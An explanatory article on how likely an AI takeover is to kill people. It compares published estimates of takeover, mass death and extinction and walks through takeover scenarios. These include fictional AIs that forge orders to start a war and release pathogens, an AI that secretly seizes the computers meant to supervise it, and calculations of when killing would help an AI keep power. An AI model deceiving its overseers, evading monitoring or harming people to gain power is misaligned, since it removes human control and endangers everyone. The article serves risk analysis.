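# How likely AI takeover is to kill people: separating the probabilities of takeover, mass death and extinction

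## What takeover, mass death and extinction each mean

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems that neither share nor serve human aims gain effectively all power over the world. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often estimate its probability, which is different from the probability that everyone dies, though listeners sometimes confuse the two. An AI with complete power could kill every human being, kill only some of them, or leave nearly everyone alive with no say in what happens next. Researchers have argued over how likely each result is after a takeover, mostly since 2022, in essays, blog posts and comment threads. Nobody has observed a takeover, so every number in the debate is a judgement, and its meaning depends heavily on what the person giving it meant by "takeover", "death" and "extinction".

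### Three scenarios

A takeover need not involve any deaths. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a questionnaire posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, describes a bloodless takeover by an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The AGI stops anyone from building a rival or settling space, and human welfare rises quickly. People in such a world might be richer and healthier than anyone today, and they might still elect mayors and parliaments, but no vote could overrule the AI. This is called disempowerment, which means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they die.

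Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* is a story in which an AI takeover causes mass death but not extinction. An AI named U3 tricks the United States and China into a war and then releases engineered pathogens. Some are "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, and people have no immunity to them. By the following January only 3% of the world's population is alive, or about 240 million people, which is easily enough to continue the species. U3 soon has enough robots to do without the survivors, but it keeps them because a little of its early moral training remains and doing so takes almost none of its resources. They live in glass domes and have no say in how the world is run.

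The best-known extinction scenario is the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the passage Vitalik Buterin (2025) quotes in *My response to AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, sets them off with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the few people left in bunkers and submarines. Both stories illustrate what the terms mean, but neither is evidence about how likely its ending is.

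Some common terms cover several of these outcomes. An existential catastrophe is a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, with or without extinction, so on a strict reading even the bloodless takeover qualifies. In the discussion of *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, one participant holds that the term plainly includes moderate permanent disempowerment, while another thinks most people use it for something worse than failing to reach a speculative potential. "P(doom)", an informal term for a single probability of disaster from AI, is even less precise.

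### How the probabilities fit together

One line of arithmetic connects takeover to extinction:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(extinction without takeover)

The middle quantity is a conditional probability, the chance of extinction if a takeover happens. The last term covers futures in which no AI takes power but humans die out anyway, for instance in a war fought with weapons that AI helped design.

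In an invented example, AI systems take over in 20 of 100 equally likely futures. Humans die out in 30% of those 20, and in 2 of the other 80 for some other reason. The probability of extinction is then 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.08, or 8%. If another forecaster accepts these numbers but puts the probability of extinction given takeover at 90%, her total is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.20, or 20%. The two forecasters agree about how hard AI is to control, so the whole gap comes from their disagreement about what happens to people after a takeover.

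The last term is the share of all futures in which extinction happens without a takeover, 2 in 100. Among the 80 futures without a takeover, the chance of extinction is 2.5%, so a forecaster who starts from that figure has to multiply it by 0.80 before adding it. The sum also requires "takeover" and "extinction" to keep the same meanings and the same deadline throughout, and forecasters disagree about both the meanings and the deadline.

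### Which events count as a takeover

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who published a set of estimates in 2023, defines takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and humans did not manage to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping people. Under this definition, a takeover need not kill anyone, and the resulting world might not even be terrible.

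Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which misaligned AIs must seize effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation. AIs are misaligned in this sense if they go egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls them. The definition excludes cases where the AIs acquired their power by paying or trading with humans and largely kept their side of the deals. It also excludes futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

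Governments and companies might hand over their work bit by bit to AI systems that do it better, pay them well for it and honour the contracts. If those systems do not care much about people, this counts as takeover under Christiano's definition but not under Greenblatt's. Few people would be likely to die in such a handover, so Christiano's broader definition raises the probability of takeover and lowers the probability of death given takeover. Multiplying his takeover figure by Greenblatt's figure for extinction given takeover is therefore likely to give too high an answer, even if each figure is right under its own definition.

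### How many dead, by when, and from what cause

Suppose 100 takeovers turned out as follows (the numbers are again invented).

| Share of humanity killed | Takeovers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Less than half | 60 |
| More than half, up to 99% | 15 |
| Over 99%, with some survivors | 10 |
| Everyone | 15 |

The probability that most people die is 40%, that over 99% die is 25%, and that humans go extinct is 15%. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers events that kill "all or almost all humans". The probability of such an event would be near 25% here, depending on where "almost all" begins. In Clymer's ending, 97% of people die, which meets the first threshold but not the other two.

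Killing 99% of people and killing everyone would both mean billions of deaths, but the difference matters greatly for the future of the species because survivors could rebuild the population. *Quick polls on AGI doom* includes a case in which an AI overheats the Earth with its own growth but saves around a thousand people in a bunker, and their descendants later repopulate the planet. Humanity avoids extinction in this case even though only about one person in eight million survives.

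The probabilities also depend on the deadline. Christiano's estimate for most humans dying covers the 10 years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Greenblatt counts extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years. Suppose an AI seizes power eight years into Christiano's window, and waste heat from its factories kills everyone fifteen years later. Greenblatt would count this extinction, but it comes too late for Christiano's estimate. A forecast with a calendar date, such as "by 2050", also depends on when the forecaster expects powerful AI to arrive. If she comes to expect it later, her probability falls, even if her view of what such an AI would do stays the same.

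The condition about cause is essential when the window is as long as 300 years. Unless medicine advances enormously, ageing alone would kill everyone now living well before the deadline, and without the condition a forecaster would have to count those deaths too.

However, it is not always clear whether a takeover caused a death. In Clymer's story, human officers fire missiles at other humans, but those deaths count as takeover deaths because U3 forged the orders and the intelligence that led to the war. If two governments fought the same war with AI-designed weapons and no AI was trying to gain power, the deaths would not count. Christiano estimates such deaths separately and thinks they could come from more destructive war or terrorism during a period of very fast change. Deaths from failed takeover attempts are hard to classify. Greenblatt counts them as takeover deaths if a later attempt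 succeeds. If none does, they count as deaths without a takeover.

### Cases where it is unclear who has died

An upload is a person's mind, scanned and run on a computer. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death only if the person did not consent to it and would still object after thinking it over. A comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that many religious people would find being uploaded more frightening than dying. So if an AI scanned everyone in a town by force and destroyed their bodies, Greenblatt's definition might count one resident as killed but not her neighbour. And because extinction requires every human to be dead, a small minority who came to accept being uploaded would be enough to prevent it, even if the great majority counted as killed.

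Even consent to being uploaded can be doubtful. Another commenter imagines an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between death, a modest life in a shelter, and a far more comfortable life as an upload. Most might choose the upload, but the AI would have set the options. It is unclear how much this matters for the final numbers. Greenblatt replied at one point that treating every upload without informed consent as a death would make no big difference to his estimates, but elsewhere in the same discussion, explaining why his views had changed, he wrote that the details of what counts as extinction "might matter a bunch".

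Stored brains are harder to classify because their status depends on whether they are later revived. In the ending of *AI 2027*, robots scan the victims' brains and keep the copies "for future study or revival". Buterin calls this the scenario where everyone dies, and Cityview (2026), a local magazine in Des Moines, describes it as total extinction. Greenblatt agrees that a person whose upload is never restarted is dead. But he expects that an AI with any motive at all to run its stored minds would do so, since running some of them would take a negligible share of resources on a cosmic scale. A forecaster who shares that expectation might classify the same ending as mass killing followed by the revival of some victims. The questionnaire includes a biological version, in which the AI freezes people while the Earth is too hot to live on and thaws them once it has cooled.

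Greenblatt also counts some people as dead whose bodies are still alive. He treats a change made without informed consent as death if it turns someone into an extremely different person, or if the person would have thought it about as bad as dying. If an AI rewired every human brain to approve of the AI, for example, he would count everyone as dead. But he does not call it extinction if people knowingly choose to become something very inhuman. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that if another kind of being replaced humanity, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors had the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Her argument is about how bad extinction would be, not whether it has occurred.

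Finally, a last generation might die of old age. If an AI made everyone infertile but otherwise left them in peace, humanity would die out in little more than a century. That would count as extinction under Greenblatt's definition, because the takeover caused it and it happened within 300 years. It would not count if people had freely decided to have no more children, understanding the consequences and able to do otherwise. Survivors too few or too scattered to sustain a population are closer to the infertile case, because whatever killed the others would eventually end the species too.

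### The average death toll and the chance of extinction

Some forecasters give an expected fatality share instead of a probability. This is the average fraction of living people killed, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible takeover outcome by the fraction of people killed in that outcome, then adding the results.

Suppose Anna believes that any takeover would kill exactly 40% of humanity. Ben believes that 40% of takeovers would kill everyone and the rest would kill nobody. Both report an expected fatality share of 40%. But Anna thinks there is zero probability that a takeover would kill most people or cause extinction, while Ben puts the probability of each at 40%.

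The average alone is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. An expected fatality share of 50% is compatible with almost any probability that most people die. That probability would be zero if every takeover killed exactly half of humanity, and close to 100% if nearly every takeover killed slightly more than half. But the chance that the AI kills everyone cannot exceed the expected fatality share, because each future in which it does so adds its full probability to the average. This limit doesn't apply to extinction through infertility, which can end the species without killing anyone now alive.

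The expected fatality share, the probability that most people die and the probability of extinction differ more if a forecaster expects many takeovers to kill a large share of people but not everyone. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks the likely results are relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between. If so, the three figures are close together. Greenblatt gives more weight to outcomes in between. His 2025 estimates, conditional on takeover, are an expected fatality share of around 50% and a 25% chance of extinction, so about half of the deaths he expects occur in futures where somebody survives.

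## Forecasters who give separate numbers

Most people who publish a probability of AI disaster publish only one. Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, published several in April 2023, after people misinterpreted a few figures he had given on a podcast. Richard Ngo, Ryan Greenblatt and John Clark Levin have also given figures that separate some of the outcomes, although each divides the possibilities differently.

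### Ruined futures in which most people live

The first of Christiano's three main totals is a 22% probability of AI takeover. Of this, 15 percentage points are for takeover by AI systems that humans build. The other 7 are for futures in which those systems do not take over but build even smarter AI, and a takeover happens later.

His second total is a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that can make human labour obsolete. He attributed 11 percentage points to takeover and 9 to other causes.

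The third number is a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years. It is the sum of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for mass death from other causes, and 15 for everything else that might go permanently wrong while technology is changing very fast. His examples are people driving themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments.

The totals overlap, because a takeover that kills most people counts towards all three. Subtraction separates them into outcomes that do not overlap:

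| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% |
| No takeover, most people survive, and the future is ruined in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

On these figures, a takeover has a 50% chance of killing most people (11 out of 22). Christiano's 46% chance of disaster consists of a 20% chance that most people die and a 26% chance of a ruined future in which most people are still alive. Someone who heard only the 46% figure might well think it meant everyone dying. Of the 20 percentage points for mass death, 9 have nothing to do with takeover, so keeping AI systems under control would leave a large part of that danger in place.

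The remaining 54% includes outcomes that are terrible but not irreversible. One reader pointed out, for example, that a dictator kept in power by AI might rule for a thousand years and then fall.

The figure of one half for deaths given takeover is probably a little low, because the 11% covers only deaths in the first ten years. Another reader noticed this and calculated that if a further 3% of futures contained a takeover that killed most people after those ten years, the share would be 14 out of 22, or 64%. Christiano thought nearly all takeovers would happen within ten years of powerful AI, but this does not establish how soon afterwards people would die.

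Christiano gave a similar figure directly in the same year, in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares argued that an AI with no concern for humans would destroy them for their resources or to prevent them from building a rival. Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but he put this at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

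Christiano described these numbers as having half a significant figure, so even the first digit is doubtful. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job. He recommended against deferring to that estimate, and even more strongly against deferring to the others.

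None of his figures is strictly a probability of extinction. When a reader asked what he meant by "most", he said he meant more than half of humanity, and that his probability for this was fairly close to the average fraction of people he expected to die. But when he added up the 46%, he called the 9% for mass death without takeover "additional extinction probability". He later admitted that this was imprecise. He had assumed that the probabilities of mass death and extinction were very similar, and on reflection he thought this was roughly true but was not sure. He did not say how often a takeover that killed most people would kill everyone.

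### Newer figures for takeover

Christiano has since become much more worried about an early takeover. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three lectures he gave in November 2026, when he was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hoped precautions would make it much lower, but thought the risk was still exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

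The coin flip is close to the figure he gave in 2023 for a similar, though not identical, condition. Replying to a reader that year, he put the chance of takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, and at 15% given the efforts he actually expected. His view of how soon a takeover could happen has changed more clearly. Asked about the risk over the following 6 to 12 months in an interview that same November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. He thought it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) would exist within a year.

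Press reports dropped some of the qualifications from these answers. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gave the first as a plain estimate, although Christiano had been saying which of two round numbers was nearer. A day later, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a figure near 50% over three years if AI companies took no proactive steps. In the lecture, Christiano mentioned three years when he said that the risk is high. He compared the odds to a coin flip a little later, with a condition about speed but no deadline. The two figures therefore have different time windows and conditions, but someone who saw both headlines could easily think that he had raised his estimate fivefold overnight.

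The lecture also defined takeover differently. A takeover meant that AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Unlike the 2023 definition, this one depends only on who has power, not on what the AI systems value.

He was less precise about deaths. He called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition, or shortly afterwards if humans could not maintain a habitable environment. In 2023 he had used the same phrase about billions of deaths and meant roughly 50%, but "many people" could be far fewer than billions. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Heart disease and cancer each cause roughly a fifth of deaths in rich countries, so if he meant this literally, he thought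 a typical listener had about a 20% chance or more of dying in an AI accident. One remark from a lecture is weak evidence of his view, especially as "AI accident" might cover more than takeover.

The 50% figure comes from estimates about all takeovers, most of which he expected to involve AI at least powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. A takeover in 2027 might involve weaker systems, and it could be more or less deadly than the average. Combining the old and new figures (10% × 50% = 5%) may therefore misstate the chance of most people dying in a takeover within a year.

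### A third of the probability left unassigned

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied to Christiano's 2023 post with a sketch of his own views. He gave a 24% probability of takeover, 31% of doom, 36% of a fine outcome and 33% of something he could not classify. The doom figure includes takeover, so the last three figures add up to 100%.

Ngo listed his assumptions without showing the multiplication, but it is possible to reconstruct it:

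1. He set aside 33% for what he called Knightian uncertainty, a term for uncertainty too deep to express as ordinary probabilities. He meant that events might not fit any of his categories. This leaves 67%.
2. He gave a 10% chance that people would misuse AI, for example to make weapons, with existentially bad results. Ten per cent of 67% is about 7%, which leaves about 60%.
3. He thought it somewhat more likely that people would solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what their developers intend, before an AI could take over the world. He split the remaining cases 60 to 40. Sixty per cent of 60% is 36%, his figure for a fine outcome, and 40% of 60% is 24%, his figure for takeover.
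4. Takeover and misuse together make 31%, his figure for doom.

Ngo then added that in about half of the takeovers he was picturing, many humans end up living pretty reasonable lives, so the probability that everyone dies is more like 15–20% than 30%. This range fits the arithmetic. Half of 24% is 12%, and adding the misuse disasters brings the total to 19% if all of them killed everyone, or a little over 15% if half of them did. However, this calculation assumes that everyone dies in the other half of the takeovers, and Ngo may have been thinking of some with a few miserable survivors.

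Ngo's 15–20% covers only the futures he felt able to classify, so anyone who quotes it as his complete estimate of extinction is assuming that people never die out in the remaining third. If people died out as often in those futures as in the classified ones, the probability of extinction would be between 22% and 30%. Ngo did not claim this, and it would be odd to be confident about the death rate in futures he could not describe.

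Ngo noticed that many of his numbers were close to Christiano's, but he guessed that this mostly showed how little information such numbers carry. The main difference he saw was that he was more sceptical of disasters without a takeover, because he thought the world was very robust and would take active effort to derail. Christiano's total for irreversible damage included 24 percentage points from causes other than takeover, while Ngo's included about 7. Christiano replied that the world seemed reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures that nothing outside would correct, and Ngo agreed.

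### Estimates that start from a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt's first published figures cover only what would happen after a takeover. In a 2023 comment on the post by Soares, he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people. If it did, he thought there was a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together, these figures imply a 33% chance of extinction given takeover, and a 17% chance that more than 99% of people die but some survive.

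Another commenter asked why the first figure was so high, given Greenblatt's arguments on the other side. Greenblatt answered that after thinking a bit more he felt it was "more like 1⁄3 ish today". He later edited the original comment to say that mass death and extinction now seemed notably less likely to him, with new figures of perhaps 40% for more than half of people being killed and 20% for more than 99%.

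The original 50% and the revised 40% have different thresholds, so comparing them understates how much he changed his mind. His estimate of the probability that more than 99% of people would die fell from 50% to 20%. He did not give a new figure for extinction, but it could not be above 20%, because killing everyone also means killing more than 99%. If extinction still made up two-thirds of that probability, the figure for extinction would be about 13%.

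Greenblatt also did not count it as killing if an AI froze everyone's brains and revived them later, or if it let everyone live out a normal lifespan but did not allow human civilisation to continue after that. His 2025 essay for Redwood Research gave a 25% chance of extinction, higher than the 20% maximum consistent with his edited comment. Part of the difference could come from the essay's broader definition of extinction, which also covers a last generation dying of old age.

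One commenter under the same post had expected higher figures. The commenter had believed that practically everyone in the field thought an unaligned AI had a more than 90% chance of killing everyone, and was now unsure what people meant by "P(doom)".

John Clark Levin approached the question from the other direction in 2026. He divided all futures by how many people a superintelligence kills, whether or not it takes over:

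- There is a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny fraction survive, in zoo-like conditions without any power.
- There is an 8% chance that it kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people.
- There is a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%, which could still mean tens of millions of deaths.

Levin then wrote that, conditional on takeover, this comes to around 89% expected fatalities. He did not mention takeover when describing his three groups, but to get this figure he must have counted the first two as takeovers and the third as no takeover. If practically everyone dies in the first group, half of humanity dies on average in the second, and almost nobody dies in the third, the expected fatality share over all futures is 0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.33, or 33%. Dividing this by 0.37, the combined probability of the first two groups, gives 89%.

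This choice greatly affects the result. An AI that seized all power without bloodshed would fall into Levin's third group, but Christiano and Greenblatt would call it a takeover. If 10 of the 63 points were bloodless takeovers, the probability of takeover would be 47% and the expected fatality share given takeover would be 0.33 ÷ 0.47, or 70%. If 29 points were, the expected share would be 0.33 ÷ 0.66, or 50%, the same as Greenblatt's 2025 figure.

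Levin presented his 89% as significantly higher than Greenblatt's estimate, and numerically closer to those of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect almost everyone to die. Some, possibly most, of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt comes from leaving out bloodless takeovers. The two would probably still disagree about extinction. Even if 29 of the 63 points were takeovers, Levin's first group would make up 44% of all takeovers (29 out of 66), whereas Greenblatt's figure for extinction is 25%. These figures are not exactly comparable, though, because Levin's group includes outcomes in which a few people survive in a zoo.

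### Comparing the estimates

These forecasters are easiest to compare by what each expects if a takeover happens. Christiano's 2023 figures imply that most people die in about half of takeovers. Ngo's imply that everyone dies in up to about half. Greenblatt, in a revised comment, gives a 40% chance that more than half of people die. Levin's figures imply a chance of at least 78% (29 out of 37), but only if bloodless takeovers are not counted.

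The similarity of the first three estimates is weak evidence that they are right. Ngo was replying to Christiano and had read his numbers, and Greenblatt was writing under a post where Christiano had also commented. The three forecasters had heard many of the same arguments, and none of them had a model or past cases to check the results against. Christiano said in his 2026 lecture that any number for takeover expressed someone's subjective opinion, and this is at least as true of estimates of how many people would die.

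In the table below, an asterisk marks a probability conditional on takeover. The other probabilities are unconditional. "Implied" marks a figure calculated from the forecaster's numbers.

| Author and date | Definition and time window | Takeover | Mass death | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023 | AIs govern the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping; deaths within 10 years of powerful AI | 22% | Over half die: 20%, including 11% from takeover; 50%* implied | No separate figure |
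| Ngo, 2023 | An AI takes over before people solve alignment; no deadline | 24% | No separate figure | 15–20%, from all classified causes |
| Greenblatt, 2023, under Soares | Misaligned AI takes over; frozen and later revived people do not count as killed; no deadline | Not estimated | Over 99% die: 50%* | 33%* implied |
| Greenblatt, later edit of the same comment | As above | Not estimated | Over half die: 40%*; over 99% die: 20%* | At most 20%* implied |
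| Greenblatt, 2025, for Redwood Research | Misaligned AIs seize effectively all power; extinction within 300 years | Not estimated | Expected fatality share: about 50%* | 25%* |
| Levin, 2026 | Takeover apparently means that a superintelligence kills more than 1% of people; no deadline | 37% implied | Over half die: 29–37% implied; expected fatality share: 89%* | At most 29%, since the group includes a tiny remnant |
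| Christiano, November 2026, in Christiano and Wiblin and Patel | AIs call the shots and people cannot stop them | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year; about a coin flip with the fastest development | "Reasonably likely" that many die* | No separate figure |

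## Deaths during the seizure of power

An AI could kill a large part of humanity while taking power, before it had any use for people's land or energy. It might fight a war, carry out a threat, or make a failed attempt that still killed many people. It might win and then keep killing because its hold on power was weak. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt groups all of these as deaths from the takeover itself, and he thinks they could amount to most of humanity or almost no one. The range is wide largely because nobody knows how strong the AI would be compared with the people resisting it.

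### War, threats and failed attempts

Two sides with conflicting goals often avoid war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model, a standard theory of why states fight, to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. In this model, two sides can either divide the resources they both want or fight over them. Fighting destroys some of the resources, so some division would always leave both sides better off than a war.

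Suppose the resources are worth 100, each side would lose 10 in a war whoever wins, and the AI has a 60% chance of winning everything. The AI can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and the humans can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so any deal that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better for both. But if the humans wrongly believe that they have a 70% chance of winning, they expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war and will refuse anything less. The AI still wants at least 50, which makes a total of 110 when only 100 is available, so no deal is possible.

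Goldstein thinks this kind of mistake is especially likely between humans and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has ever fought such a war. He also thinks an AI that is quickly getting stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms, since it will soon be able to demand better ones. Humans might therefore decide to fight while they still have a chance of winning.

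Goldstein also argues that the war could be more destructive than wars between humans because it might be harder to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or treat prisoners decently. Each expects the other to keep to these limits, and that expectation depends on similarities between the two sides. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so there might be no obvious limits for both sides to observe, and they could end up in a total war that neither wanted.

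People could also die if an AI carried out a threat. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that a fairly weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then follow through. An AI with no record of carrying out threats might have to do so at least once before anyone believed it. Governments might also refuse to give in to a threat that turned out to be real.

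Failed attempts could kill many people before any AI succeeded. Another commenter under the same post thought that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity might well lack the means. Greenblatt adds that the danger grows with the number of separate rogue AIs, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them would gain from mass killing. If each of 20 such AIs had an independent 5% chance of being able and willing to cause a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The numbers are invented, and copies of one model would probably not behave independently, but the calculation shows why Greenblatt thinks safety measures could save many lives at this stage even if they did not prevent an eventual takeover.

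### Why a weaker AI may kill more people

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman described to Patel an early and a late version of how an AI takeover might happen. In the early version, the AI has great intellectual ability but controls little machinery, and people can still destroy its servers. It therefore has to rely on bargaining with human factions and on methods that take more knowledge than equipment, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

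In the late version, the AI secretly takes control of the computers that are supposed to supervise it, then waits. People believe that all is well and keep building robots, factories and automated weapons, partly because they fear falling behind rival countries. The takeover could then consist of an army disobeying its government's order. Nobody would need to die, since the humans would have no forces left to fight with.

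If an AI waits to seize power, its developers might discover what it is doing or replace it with a newer model. It might well act early for this reason, even though it would be less likely to succeed and the fighting would kill more people.

The difference between the two versions can be put as a rough calculation. The AI's gain from mass killing, as a share of everything it could win, is

chance of success with mass killing − chance of success without it

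A weak AI may have a reason to kill people while seizing power even if a stronger AI that cares about them equally does not. Suppose each would give up one millionth of everything it could win to keep people alive. If mass killing would raise the weak AI's chance of success from 60% to 80%, its expected gain from killing is 20% of everything, which is 200,000 times what it would give up to spare people. If the stronger AI's chance of failure is only one in a billion, killing can gain it at most a billionth of everything, which is a thousandth of what it would give up.

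Christiano thinks a very powerful AI would be in the second position. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt thinks a very weak motive to keep humans alive would probably not prevent many deaths during the takeover, though a strong one could.

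An AI also needs the means to kill on a large scale, so the weakest AIs are not necessarily the most dangerous. Goldstein leaves out systems much weaker than humanity because they pose little risk, and vastly stronger ones because they would not be in a strategic conflict with humanity. The worst case for deaths in a war is probably somewhere in between, where an AI is strong enough to kill billions of people but still weak enough to benefit from doing so.

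An AI could also have a reason to kill people after it had taken over. Greenblatt describes a takeover that leaves the AI ahead but not completely dominant, so humans are still at least a slight threat. Killing most of them might then improve its odds of keeping power by a little or a lot.

### Whether survivors could build a rival

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even a very powerful AI would have a reason to kill everyone, because humans who had just built one superintelligence might build another. The second AI could challenge the first even if humans themselves could not. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than securing all of the AI's infrastructure against whatever humans built next, and easier than monitoring people who would be trying to evade surveillance.

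A commenter replied that surveillance would take very few resources. An AI could assign several superintelligent police to every living person, and running them would take little energy compared with the energy in the person's food. The police could also look after the place where people lived. They would use the same AI and robots as the rest of the AI's society, so the AI would only need to make more of them.

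A rough calculation supports this reply, but only for an AI that has had time to grow. A human body uses about 100 watts. If policing each person took ten times as much, policing 8 billion people would take 8 trillion watts. That is about one part in 50 trillion of the sun's output, a negligible amount for an AI that could collect most of the sun's energy. But it is also roughly 40% of the energy humanity uses today, which would be a very heavy burden for an AI that had just taken over the present economy. Even at 100 watts per person, policing would take about 4% of the world's energy. The AI would also not yet have the robots to do it.

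However, an early AI might not have to watch everyone. Training a superintelligence would probably take many advanced chips, which come from a few very complicated factories. The AI could seize those factories and the large data centres and leave most people alone. This would be less secure than killing everyone, since people might hide some chips or find a way to manage with fewer. But killing everyone would not remove the danger completely, because the AI could still lose control of a successor it had built.

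Soares was writing about an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. Such an AI would kill people if that took even slightly fewer resources than policing them, so the fact that policing takes few resources doesn't rebut his argument as he stated it. That fact does matter for an AI that cares about people very slightly, because even that much care would outweigh a saving of less than a trillionth. Soares has said that his post was not meant to settle whether an AI would care at all.

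### Levin's case for few deaths or nearly total death

John Clark Levin gives only an 8% chance to outcomes in which between 1% and 99% of people die, partly because he thinks people would fight back. If an AI's factories were about to boil the oceans, humans would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI in time or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest lived on, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, even though killing them would probably be easier, but not enough to mind killing billions by accident.

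Levin also thinks that human defences would hold up fairly well until they suddenly collapsed. Hospitals and drug factories keep deaths in a pandemic far lower than they would otherwise be, but deaths can rise more than tenfold if the hospitals are overwhelmed and the factories close. An army can protect civilians from massacre, but only until it is defeated. Similarly, Levin expects that once armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains had failed, nothing would be left to stop a hostile superintelligence from killing everyone.

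Finally, he argues that few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and Levin says that roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few crashes have the speed and angle that would kill about half the passengers. Weapons can also quickly grow more powerful than that outcome would require. Before 1945 nobody could destroy a city centre in an instant, and within a few decades humans had the weapons to do it tens of thousands of times over.

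Levin adds that a rogue AI may not be rational. He says that current AI systems usually defy people because they have slipped into a confused or malicious persona, and that an AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself. If he is right, calculating the resources needed for policing would not predict what such an AI did.

### Comparing Levin's view with Greenblatt's

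Greenblatt expects much more killing short of extinction. He guesses that the takeover itself, leaving aside extinction from later industrial growth, would kill about 25% of people on average and have a 5% chance of causing extinction. Extinction therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the deaths he expects at this stage. In a 2023 comment, he called a "bloody and horrible conflict" between AIs and humanity reasonably likely, but thought it unlikely to kill more than 99% of people. He later said that a conflict this deadly was plausible, though he was not confident it would happen.

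Levin's comparisons are weaker than they first appear. A plane crash strikes everyone aboard at once, but people are spread across every continent and thousands of islands. Disasters that strike whole populations often kill an intermediate share. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and the Second World War killed about 3% of the world's. A tenfold increase in pandemic deaths could also mean a rise from 1% of the population to 10%, which is still in Levin's middle group.

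His comparison with genocide is harder to dismiss. The Nazis murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews, and a major reason the figure was not higher is that Allied armies defeated them. After an AI takeover, no outside army would be left to stop the killing. Governments have had enough nuclear weapons to destroy thousands of cities for decades and have not done it, so the ability to kill everyone does not show that an AI would use it. But governments have held back partly because they fear retaliation, and an AI with complete power would have nobody to fear.

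Levin's point about resistance holds only if the AI has to kill people to stop them. Most wars end when one side can't or won't go on fighting, usually with most of its people still alive. In Shulman's late version of a takeover, humans lose their armed forces almost at once, and the easiest way to take power is without killing anyone. In that case, the AI would not need the finely balanced attitude that Levin finds so unlikely. People might resist if its factories later made most of the planet uninhabitable, but they would have few means of doing so.

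Levin and Greenblatt make different assumptions about how long an AI would be strong enough to kill billions but too weak to control the survivors easily. Levin pictures a superintelligence that either stays under control or soon becomes powerful enough to kill everyone many times over. Greenblatt allows for weaker AIs, repeated attempts and incomplete victories. An AI might then kill a large share of humanity while it was weak, and stop once it could control the rest with almost no effort. Clymer's story, in which 3% of people survive, roughly follows this pattern.

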